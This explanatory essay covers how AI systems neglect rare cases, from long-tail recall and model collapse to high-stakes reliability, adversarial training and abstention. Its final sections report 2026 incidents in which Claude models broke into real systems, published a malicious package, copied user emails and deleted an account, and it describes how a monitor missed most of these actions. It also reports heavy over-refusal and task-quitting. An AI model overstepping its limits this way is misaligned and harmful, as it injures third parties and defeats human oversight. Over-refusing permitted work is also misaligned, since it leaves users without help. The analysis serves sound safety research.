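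Another study, which did not use models to sort its questions, also found that recall improves with size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others had fewer than 50. The researchers checked whether the references were real and fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

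where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within each family.

The formula implies that size can compensate for rarity. In the middle of the curve, quality is about 8 points lower for a topic with a tenth as many publications, while a tenfold increase in size raises quality by about 22 points in Meta's Llama family. By this rough estimate, a model a little more than twice as large makes up for a topic being ten times rarer.

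Smith and colleagues suggest that rare facts are lost first because concepts interfere with each other inside the network, although their data do not prove it. A network has to store more concepts than it has independent directions, so the concepts overlap. Seeing a fact more often strengthens its signal, so rare facts have the weakest signals and are the most easily lost. Adding parameters reduces the overlap. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites theoretical work in which rare features suffer most of the interference.

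### Why reasoning compresses and isolated facts do not

A few lines of code can add any two numbers of up to ten digits, even though there are 10²⁰ such pairs. Similarly, a model that has learned the procedure doesn't need to store the answers. Better training can also produce shorter or more reliable procedures, which helps explain why a small new model can match a large old one at reasoning.

The year an institution was founded cannot be worked out from a general rule. As Li points out, general knowledge can narrow it to a plausible range, such as 1500 to 2025, but picking one year out of about 500 still takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A thousand unrelated institutions take about 9,000 bits, because knowing 999 of the years doesn't reduce the bits needed for the last. According to measurements that Li cites, a network can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Each year therefore needs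 at least two to five parameters, plus more to identify the institution. Better training can help a network use more of this capacity but cannot help it exceed the limit.

Much knowledge lies between these extremes. A capital is often its country's largest city, so a model that has learned this pattern needs extra bits mainly for exceptions such as Canberra. A more general model has better rules, so it should have fewer facts to memorise, although some will always remain. Someone who understands tides, for instance, can replace a long tide table with a short calculation and a few local measurements.

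A model also has to see a fact often enough to learn it, and a famous subject can have obscure facts. Among entities with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, the models in Li's study gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Thousands of documents mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. Testers who choose questions by the fame of the subject can easily miss this gap.

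### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they showed the model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to continue. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly in more than half of its attempts.

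Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they could not recall 26–34%, and with reasoning the figure fell to 11–12%. The table compares facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least-visited pages | Most-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
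| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 83% | about 96% |

Most of the models' added difficulty with rare facts was in recalling them, and reasoning closed about two-fifths of the recall gap between rare and common facts. Reasoning seems to help models find facts they have stored. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

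These facts are only moderately rare, since all of them are in Wikipedia. Reasoning helps less with more obscure facts. In Li's tests, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points and made no difference in the most obscure tier. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about giving models longer to reason.

Developers can use the same method to choose a remedy. If a model can complete a rare fact in its original passage but can't answer a plain question about it, reasoning or better prompting may help. If it fails at both, it probably needs more capacity, more examples or an outside source.

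Larger models can also remember the usual account of something and leave out a less common one. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, and tested whether 32 models could give both accounts. The best model did so 52.4% of the time. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, growing from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters had these effects:

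| | 2 billion | 397 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gave both accounts | 1.7% | 32.3% |
| Gave only one | 17.0% | 59.2% |
| Gave neither, or added a wrong answer | 81.4% | 8.5% |

The share of one-sided answers more than tripled, but most of these answers replaced complete failures, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the minority account was neglected more. Among responses that gave at least one account and no wrong answer, the share that gave both rose from 9% to 35%. Omitting the minority account also isn't always a mistake. For example, one question has two birth dates for Mother Teresa, 26 and 27 August 1910, but the second is the date of her baptism.

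A model that stores more facts is not necessarily better at declining to answer when it lacks one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently make up fewer answers. Training seems to matter more. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer one of Li's obscure questions correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining, whereas the small versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in only 3–4% of such cases. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that in long answers, larger models made fewer errors at the start, but their error rate rose faster as the answer went on.

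### When a common fact displaces a rare one

*Overshadowing* happens when a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. For example, a model asked to end "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts" may still write "words". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models did this more often.

They built training statements from random words and word fragments, so that nothing the models had read elsewhere could affect the result. The statements came in two types that shared most of their wording but had a short distinguishing part and different answers. One type outnumbered the other by between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. After training models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on these statements, the researchers measured

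R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

An R of 0 means the model never gives the common answer in place of the rare one, while an R of 1 means it is equally likely to give the common answer to either prompt, so the part that distinguishes the prompts has no effect.

R rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the two types:

R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio and α and P₀ are constants. Formulas of the same form, with different constants, described the effects of the relative length of the shared wording and of the size of the model. The researchers then trained existing models on invented facts in ordinary English, and the formulas predicted how often overshadowing would occur with an average relative error of 8%.

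Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of size to compression. They argue that a larger model is better at finding the common pattern and therefore more likely to absorb the rare statement into it. In the 2020 experiments on overparameterisation, larger networks also did worse on rare groups when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. The mathematical argument in the overshadowing paper treats size as a constant, so the evidence for the effect of size is purely experimental.

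That evidence has limits. The main experiments used synthetic data, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the largest in Li's study. The models also came from several families, so they differed in design as well as size. The training data stayed the same across model sizes, whereas developers usually give larger models more data. The logarithmic law must also fail at some point, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

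Even if the law holds for much larger models, it is compatible with better recall of rare facts. Li counted correct answers, while Zhang and colleagues counted one type of error and divided it by the model's success on common prompts. Both numbers can rise together, as in this invented example:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Common prompt, correct answer | 50% | 90% |
| Rare prompt, correct answer | 10% | 40% |
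| Rare prompt, common answer | 20% | 54% |
| Rare prompt, some other wrong answer | 70% | 6% |
| R | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The large model answers four times as many rare prompts correctly, but when it fails, it usually gives the common answer. That could make it more dangerous in some uses, because the common answer is plausible and a reader may not notice that it answers a different question.

The two studies also used different kinds of question. Li added details to prevent confusion between similar names, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their prompts easy to confuse. A tester looking for overshadowing should therefore write pairs of questions that differ in one important detail and check whether the answer changes when it should.

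### Exceptions that a model can reason out

Limits on memory matter much less when an exception follows from what the model has already learned. In late 2026, AI systems found exceptions that no human had known about.

On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some polyhedra are exceptions and that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the disproof. On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture, which said that every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Anthropic model found the counterexample, according to *Has an artificial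 intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026).

Nobody had found either answer before, so neither was in the training data. Such results do not fit Marcus's view that neural networks extrapolate badly. The systems did build on earlier mathematics. A committee of experts accepted OpenAI's October proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). This dependence hardly weakens the evidence, because many unfamiliar situations require combining known ideas in new ways.

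The implications of these results are less clear for rare cases that nobody checks. A proof checker lets a system fail many times and keep only the success. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Without a checker, the system has to act on one answer, which is right only 1% of the time. A system could therefore solve famous problems and still be unreliable on its first attempt at an unusual one.

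A conjecture also defines exactly what would count as an exception. A driving system first has to notice that something is unusual, and if it doesn't, it may never start the reasoning that would have led to the right action. Tests of reasoning usually skip this step because the question makes it clear that there is a problem to solve.

The mathematical results are therefore good evidence of what models can work out when someone poses a clear problem and can check the answer. They are weaker evidence of how often models will do so unprompted. People can also check programs against thorough tests, and weather forecasts against the weather that follows. In many other settings, people may realise that a case was unusual only after the model has made a mistake.

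### What later processing removes

Even if a model learns a rare case in training, users may never benefit from it. Badhe and colleagues trace the loss of rare cases to four stages: the training objective, how the network represents what it learns, later training for helpfulness and safety, and how the model generates answers.

Developers also discard many web pages that a filter rates as low in quality before training. Pan and colleagues took their facts from pages that such a filter would reject, and the three best models still gave at least one correct account of more than 97% of those facts. The researchers kept only facts they could confirm elsewhere, which probably explains why the filters did so little damage. A model would be more likely to miss a fact that appears only on rejected pages.

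Safety training can make a model decline questions it could have answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the drop probably reflects caution, although we can't tell from the scores how many of the declined questions Sonnet 4 would have got right.

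The way a program chooses words can also remove rare answers. In *nucleus sampling*, the program keeps only the most likely next words, stopping once their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%. If the common answer has a probability of 96% and a rare one has 3%, the program will never produce the rare one, however many times the user asks.

Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a trained model. *Pruning* deletes some of its connections, and *quantisation* stores its parameters with fewer digits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that pruning image classifiers barely changed their overall accuracy but disproportionately reduced their accuracy on a small set of unusual images. Feldman's theorem would lead us to expect this uneven loss.

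Pruning also seems to harm memory before reasoning. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that removing more than about 30% of a language model's parameters significantly reduced its recall of facts from training. The model largely kept its ability to use information in the prompt even with 60–70% removed. Training a smaller model from scratch had much the same effects.

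Replacing a large model with a small one that reasons equally well will therefore probably lose rare facts. By Li's fitted line, a model a tenth of the size would score about 16 points lower on the obscure questions, but a benchmark that mostly tests reasoning might show no difference.

Losses can also build up from one model to the next when developers train on text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text from its predecessor and repeated the process over several generations. Rare content disappeared first, and the output eventually bore little resemblance to the original text, a decline they called *model collapse*.

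Chance alone can remove rare cases in this way. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and the next model trains on an equally large random sample of its output. If a kind of case occurs once in the original data, the first sample will miss it with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%, and no later model can recover it. After ten generations the probability of loss is about 84%, and even for a kind that started with ten examples it is about 18%.

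Keeping the original data prevents this kind of loss. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less decline when they kept just 10% of it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers normally add new data to the old instead of replacing it. In their experiments with text, images and molecules, adding data avoided the collapse that replacing it caused. For a simple linear model, they proved that the expected error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times the first model's error, however many generations follow.

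Later work has not fully settled the matter. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that several of the best-known collapse scenarios are easy to avoid. But Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in a simplified setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both this result and the linear bound concern average error, which can stay low while rare kinds of case disappear. A developer who uses synthetic data should therefore also check how many of the rare kinds in the original data remain in the new dataset.

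### Where looking things up helps

A model doesn't have to remember a fact it can look up. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this with about 14,000 questions on subjects of varying popularity. Access to outside text helped most with the obscure subjects, and small models with access did better than much larger models without it. Lookup would also identify the invented software packages, since public registries list the real ones.

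The system has to detect when it needs to look something up, and overshadowing makes this harder because the model already has a plausible answer. One solution is to require a search for certain kinds of question, such as drug doses or local laws, however confident the model is. A search can also miss a minority account if the first few pages all repeat the usual one.

A model may also ignore the source it retrieves. Zhang and colleagues tested this with NQ-Swap, in which the supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training and the model should follow the passage. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave the passage's answer only 8.5% of the time. The researchers raised this to 26.8% with a method that finds the neglected part of the prompt and gives it more influence on the answer. Current models are far larger and may do better, but developers should test whether changing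 the source changes the answer.

A model can't look up information that nobody has recorded, such as the depth of the water on a road that flooded ten minutes ago. A self-driving car approaching that road needs a sensor to measure the depth, or a rule to stop when the depth is unknown.

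## Deciding which neglected cases are dangerous

Forgetting when a small museum opened and misjudging the depth of a flooded road are both ways of neglecting a rare case, but only one of them can kill someone. Developers can't test or fix every rare case, so they need a way to pick out the dangerous ones. Four questions help:

1. How costly is a miss?
2. Can anyone undo the error?
3. How many copies of the system act alike?
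4. Can the system notice an unfamiliar case and stop?

### How costly is a miss?

Suppose two systems each handle a million cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Cost of each failure | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |

System B is more accurate and does 100,000 times as much harm. Accuracy only counts failures, whereas harm also depends on what each failure costs. Over n cases, the expected harm is

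H = n Σₖ pₖ eₖ cₖ

where pₖ is the share of cases that belong to kind k, eₖ is the error rate on that kind, and cₖ is the cost of one error. Average-loss training normally leaves out cₖ.

Suppose a model always fails on a kind of case that comes up once in 100,000. Over a million cases, it makes 10 such errors. If each error does 1 unit of harm, the total is 10 units, and if each does a million, the total is 10 million. A developer can ignore the errors in the first situation but not in the second, even though the model fails equally often in both.

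Rough estimates of harm are often good enough. Even if the estimate for system B were a thousand times too high, B would still do 100 times as much harm as A. Problems arise when people leave out a harm altogether because they never imagined it.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that this can happen even when nothing in the world changes, because people treat some possible disasters as impossible and overrate the choices that lead to them. One of their examples is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008. They say that only investors' beliefs about the bank changed in its last 72 hours, but this is contestable, since Lehman had been losing heavily on property for months.

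Their proofs show that when people misjudge probabilities, the plan that looks best to them can differ from the best one, even in a problem with only three states and two steps. They also show that a learner with these misjudgements gets closer to the distorted picture, not the true one, as it gains experience. More data therefore won't correct a list of harms if the people who wrote it and the people who labelled the data share a blind spot. The proofs don't establish how often this happens.

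A developer cannot fix the problem by raising every estimate either, because people also exaggerate some rare risks. Lee and colleagues give the example of an insurance policy that costs 15 and covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Most people would buy it, although the expected loss is only 10.

### Can anyone undo the error?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes settings by how much a few bad decisions matter. In a *low-stakes* setting they matter very little, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In a *high-stakes* setting, a single wrong action can do severe or irreversible harm.

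Average performance is enough in a low-stakes setting because developers can use mistakes as training data. A shop's recommendation system serves a new kind of customer badly at first but improves once the developer retrains it on their purchases, so nobody has to foresee that kind of customer.

Christiano makes this precise with three numbers. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, to about

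ρk√T

The shortfall per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, it is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. But if a single decision can cause a loss of a million, the shortfall after 100 million decisions is still about 10,000 per decision, which is too large to be reassuring.

Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for gradient descent only when the loss is bowl-shaped, and a neural network's loss is not. Christiano expects something similar to hold for networks but gives only informal reasons.

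In a high-stakes setting, developers can't wait for a mistake and then learn from it. The system can fail even if the mix of cases is the same as in training. A failure that occurs once in ten million cases will probably not appear among a million training examples, so ordinary training is unlikely to correct it.

#### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's model of *learning with catastrophes* describes what a developer could do instead. A system acts in a series of episodes and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each. During training, the developer can show a judge any record of what the system saw and did, and the judge decides whether the behaviour was catastrophic. The records can describe invented situations, so training can begin before the system acts in the real world. Once the system is in use, there is no time to consult the judge, and one catastrophe counts as complete failure.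 A system's performance therefore has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward it earns if there is none.

Some disasters happen whatever anyone does, so the judge should call a record catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation it could plausibly have faced. Another assumption in the model is that at least one way of behaving never produces a catastrophic record.

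The developer can't try the system in every possible situation because there are far too many. If they could, and had unlimited access to the judge, they could add each catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain, and repeat until none remained.

*Adversarial training* replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a person or program that looks for situations in which the system fails but may miss some. Christiano imagines a case in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. Finding ten more failures would then take the adversary about a thousand times as long as the search so far, and failures it had never found would still occur in the world.

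#### An early attempt at high reliability

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this approach in a project that Christiano had proposed. Their system continued short stories, and they treated any continuation in which a character was injured as a catastrophe. A small language model filtered out continuations that seemed to contain an injury.

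The researchers paid contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the filter would miss, and used another language model to paraphrase them. They then gave the contractors a tool that suggested words likely to make the filter miss an injury. After each round, they retrained the filter on the new examples.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
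| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test containing 2,447 | 2 | 2 |

Failures became harder to find on purpose but no less common by chance. The miss rate was low mostly because the filter rejected any continuation it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, yet readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. That much caution is practical for a story generator, which can always write another sentence, but not for a self-driving car, which can't refuse to drive on a quarter of all roads.

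Redwood Research, which ran the project, later judged that it had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. A member of the team took about 40 minutes to find a sentence that the filter missed, in which a character's eyes exploded. The team suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style instead of injuries in general. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, and the model was too small to learn much from them. The project is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training could do for a current model.

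#### Where the division blurs

Retraining corrects an error only if someone recognises it. A bank's model might turn down a rare type of applicant who would have repaid, and the bank would never find out because it never made the loan. Each refusal is small and reversible, yet such applicants could go without loans for years. Christiano accepts that the world could get much worse through thousands of small changes that nobody understood.

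Irreversible harm also comes in degrees. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, prefers the word "irreparable", because people can make up for some errors that they can't reverse. At the extreme, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate a severe disaster from one that permanently destroys civilisation's ability to recover. For most systems, the more practical questions are how soon someone would notice the harm and how much of it they could repair.

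### How many copies of the system act alike?

Suppose a thousand drivers each have a 1% chance of mishandling some unusual situation. On average, 10 of them will mishandle it. Now suppose a thousand cars run the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail in that situation. The average number of failures is still 10, but either all 1,000 cars will fail or none will.

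If n drivers each fail with probability q, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance in the number of failures is

nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of this. For a thousand drivers with a 1% chance of failure, it comes to:

| Correlation | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent drivers) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
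| 1 (identical copies) | 10 | 99 |

Even a modest correlation between failures makes it much more likely that a very large number will happen at once. If the harms just add up, this doesn't change the average harm. But a city's ambulances may be able to handle ten crashes in a day but not a thousand, so failures that happen together can do more damage than the same number spread out.

Shared flaws also weaken second opinions. If two doctors each miss a disease in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss it in only 1 case in 10,000. Two copies of a model with the same 1% miss rate could both miss it in close to 1 case in 100. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of the same problem on a larger scale if essential institutions come to depend on shared models, although they argue for this without measuring it.

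But uniformity also makes a flaw much easier to fix, because once someone finds it, a single update can remove it from every copy, whereas human drivers have to learn the lesson one at a time. Shared flaws are therefore most dangerous when the first failures go unnoticed or do irreparable harm. A gradual release limits the damage from flaws that show up early, but a case that arises once in a million trips probably won't occur in a small trial.

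People can also make the same mistakes as one another. Drivers take similar lessons, and investors copied one another before the 2008 financial crisis. Copies of a model can behave differently, because their inputs vary and many models generate text partly at random. A developer can estimate how similarly the copies behave by running the same rare case many times with small changes.

### Can the system notice an unfamiliar case and stop?

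A system can neglect many rare cases safely if it recognises them and either stops or hands over to someone who can cope. Suppose that stopping costs a, a mistake costs c, and the chance of a mistake is q. Stopping is worthwhile when

q > a/c

If stopping does 10 units of harm and a mistake does a million, the system should stop whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 100,000. Being 99.9% sure is not enough, because the chance of a mistake is still 100 times that threshold. Applying this rule requires very accurate confidence estimates, which are hardest to check when mistakes are rare.

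#### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Plaut, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate the basic difficulty. A system has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a high reward for ever and the other to none, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Trial and error can't help, because the system can't go back if it chooses wrongly.

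Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore add a mentor whom the system can ask. In each round, the system's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of these payoffs, which can be very low even when their average is high. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 10,000 rounds, the average is 99.9%, but the product is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

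The researchers first proved that, in the worst case, a system that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a system could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. For that case, they give an algorithm whose total added risk, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero too. The proof relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*:

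|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here x is the current situation, x′ is another situation, m gives the mentor's action, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. If the system uses the mentor's action from a similar situation, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

This assumption is harder to satisfy in rare cases. Deep and shallow water can look almost identical to a camera, yet a car should stop for deep water and drive through shallow water. The assumption can hold only if the measure of distance between cases includes depth. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs perfect measurements of similarity, which is unrealistic.

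Plaut and Liaw later replaced the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. They proved that a system can learn when to act by gradually venturing beyond familiar situations. Their proof assumes that the reward for acting never drops suddenly as situations become less familiar, so it doesn't cover hazards that begin abruptly.

#### How well systems recognise trouble

Experiments on recognising unfamiliar cases have had mixed results. Plaut describes tests in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and by the end the program collected it about 95% of the time. When the coin was somewhere else, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall.

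Plaut's team let the program hand over control to an expert player and compared methods for deciding when it should do so. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods handed over with a fixed probability at every step. This works because a program that is making no progress takes more steps and so has more chances to hand over, but it would be little use if heading for the wrong goal did immediate harm.

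Language models seem to carry better information about their own errors. Plaut's team gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was right, especially in more capable models. In models trained for chat, however, the probabilities didn't match how often the answers were right. For example, if a model assigned 90% to all its right answers and 80% to all its wrong ones, a developer could use those numbers to separate the two perfectly, but a user who took the 80% literally would expect most of the wrong answers to be right.

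Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether models would abandon risky tasks. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important, such as which of several people with the same name should receive access to a building. The table shows the average effect of two additions to the instructions, on scales from 0 to 3:

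| Addition | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The model may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The model must quit if it can't rule out harm or needs more information | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Models responded very differently to the stricter wording. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5 quit only 12% and improved from 1.8 to 2.1, while the smallest Llama model never quit.

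The loss of helpfulness may not be as small in ordinary work. The researchers used a test designed to provoke failures, so quitting was often the right choice. Most of the models also scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so they had little helpfulness to lose. Plaut also points out that the experiment did not test instructions that called for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement.

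#### Who benefits when a model abstains

Letting a model decline difficult cases can widen the gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), which covered five collections of images and text. Abstention raised average accuracy, but for some groups it lowered accuracy on the cases the model still answered. The problem was worst where the data contained spurious correlations, which can make a model confidently wrong. An invented example shows how this works:

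| | Common cases | Rare cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right if the model answers everything | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Answered if the model may abstain | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Right among those it answers | 588 (98%) | 18 (45%) | 606 (95%) |

The model now makes 22 mistakes on rare cases, down from 40. But when it answers a rare case, it is more likely to be wrong than right, and the accuracy gap between common and rare cases has grown from 30 percentage points to 53. It also declines to answer 60% of rare cases, compared with 33% of common ones. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before letting them abstain, abstention helped all the groups.

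The fallback also has to be safe in the situation where the system uses it. Pulling over is usually safe, but not when someone is under the car, as in the Cruise crash.

### The questions applied to four security incidents

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 that show how the questions apply in practice. In each, testers asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into real systems.

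The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model, which classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

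Anthropic's investigation found no single root cause for the incidents, and its report does not trace them to rarity in training. The closest link is a guess that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. That would resemble a common pattern displacing a rare one, but nobody has shown that it happened. Anthropic found that biased reasoning became less common with extra training on exercises such as impossible tasks, in which a model earned a reward only by accepting failure.

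The problem would barely affect an average score. Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The harm from the package was small, partly by luck. The company believes that all 15 computers belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. If ordinary developers had installed it, the model might have obtained their passwords as well.

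**Recovery.** PyPI removed the package within an hour. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users and deleted an account. The company may be able to restore the account from a backup, but it can't make the copied addresses private again.

**Shared errors.** Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose name was almost identical to that of the fictional target. Human testers might have confused the names too, so the exercise itself probably caused some of the agreement. The more worrying case is one of Anthropic's monitors, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour and flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid Mythos 5's written reasoning from it. Adding a second model therefore provides little protection if it relies on the first one's account of events.

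An internal research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if something had broken. It gave up every time, within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline.

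In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It went on to break into someone else's computer. These models could sometimes judge that they should stop, but they needed a working way to do it.

Warnings also lost their effect quickly. In replays, a reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A developer who relies on instructions to keep a system safe should therefore test whether those instructions still work late in a long task.

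### Is neglect the right thing to worry about?

One reason for doubt is that a capable system should be able to reason through exceptions, as AI systems did in mathematics in late 2026. This is a good objection when a system fails because it doesn't understand the case. Redwood Research thought its story filter failed partly for this reason and that a larger model would have done better.

The security incidents are harder to explain in this way, because fresh copies of Mythos 5 could recognise most of the evidence. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action:

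| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Greater capability did not steadily reduce the harmful actions. Mythos 5 did far worse than earlier models, and its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1, did much better. Anthropic cautions against reading too much into the exact figures, because the test deliberately provoked bad behaviour and a model that identified it as a simulation was correct. Even so, the pattern suggests that how a developer trains a model matters at least as much as how capable the model is.

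People neglect rare cases too, so it is fair to compare an AI system with whoever would otherwise do the job. If Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes is right, a few strange blind spots are a poor reason to prefer human drivers. The comparison is harder when one flaw could cause many irreparable failures at once, because a long safety record provides little evidence about an event that has yet to happen. People can also pass their neglect on to AI systems, since they choose the training data and decide which errors count as serious.

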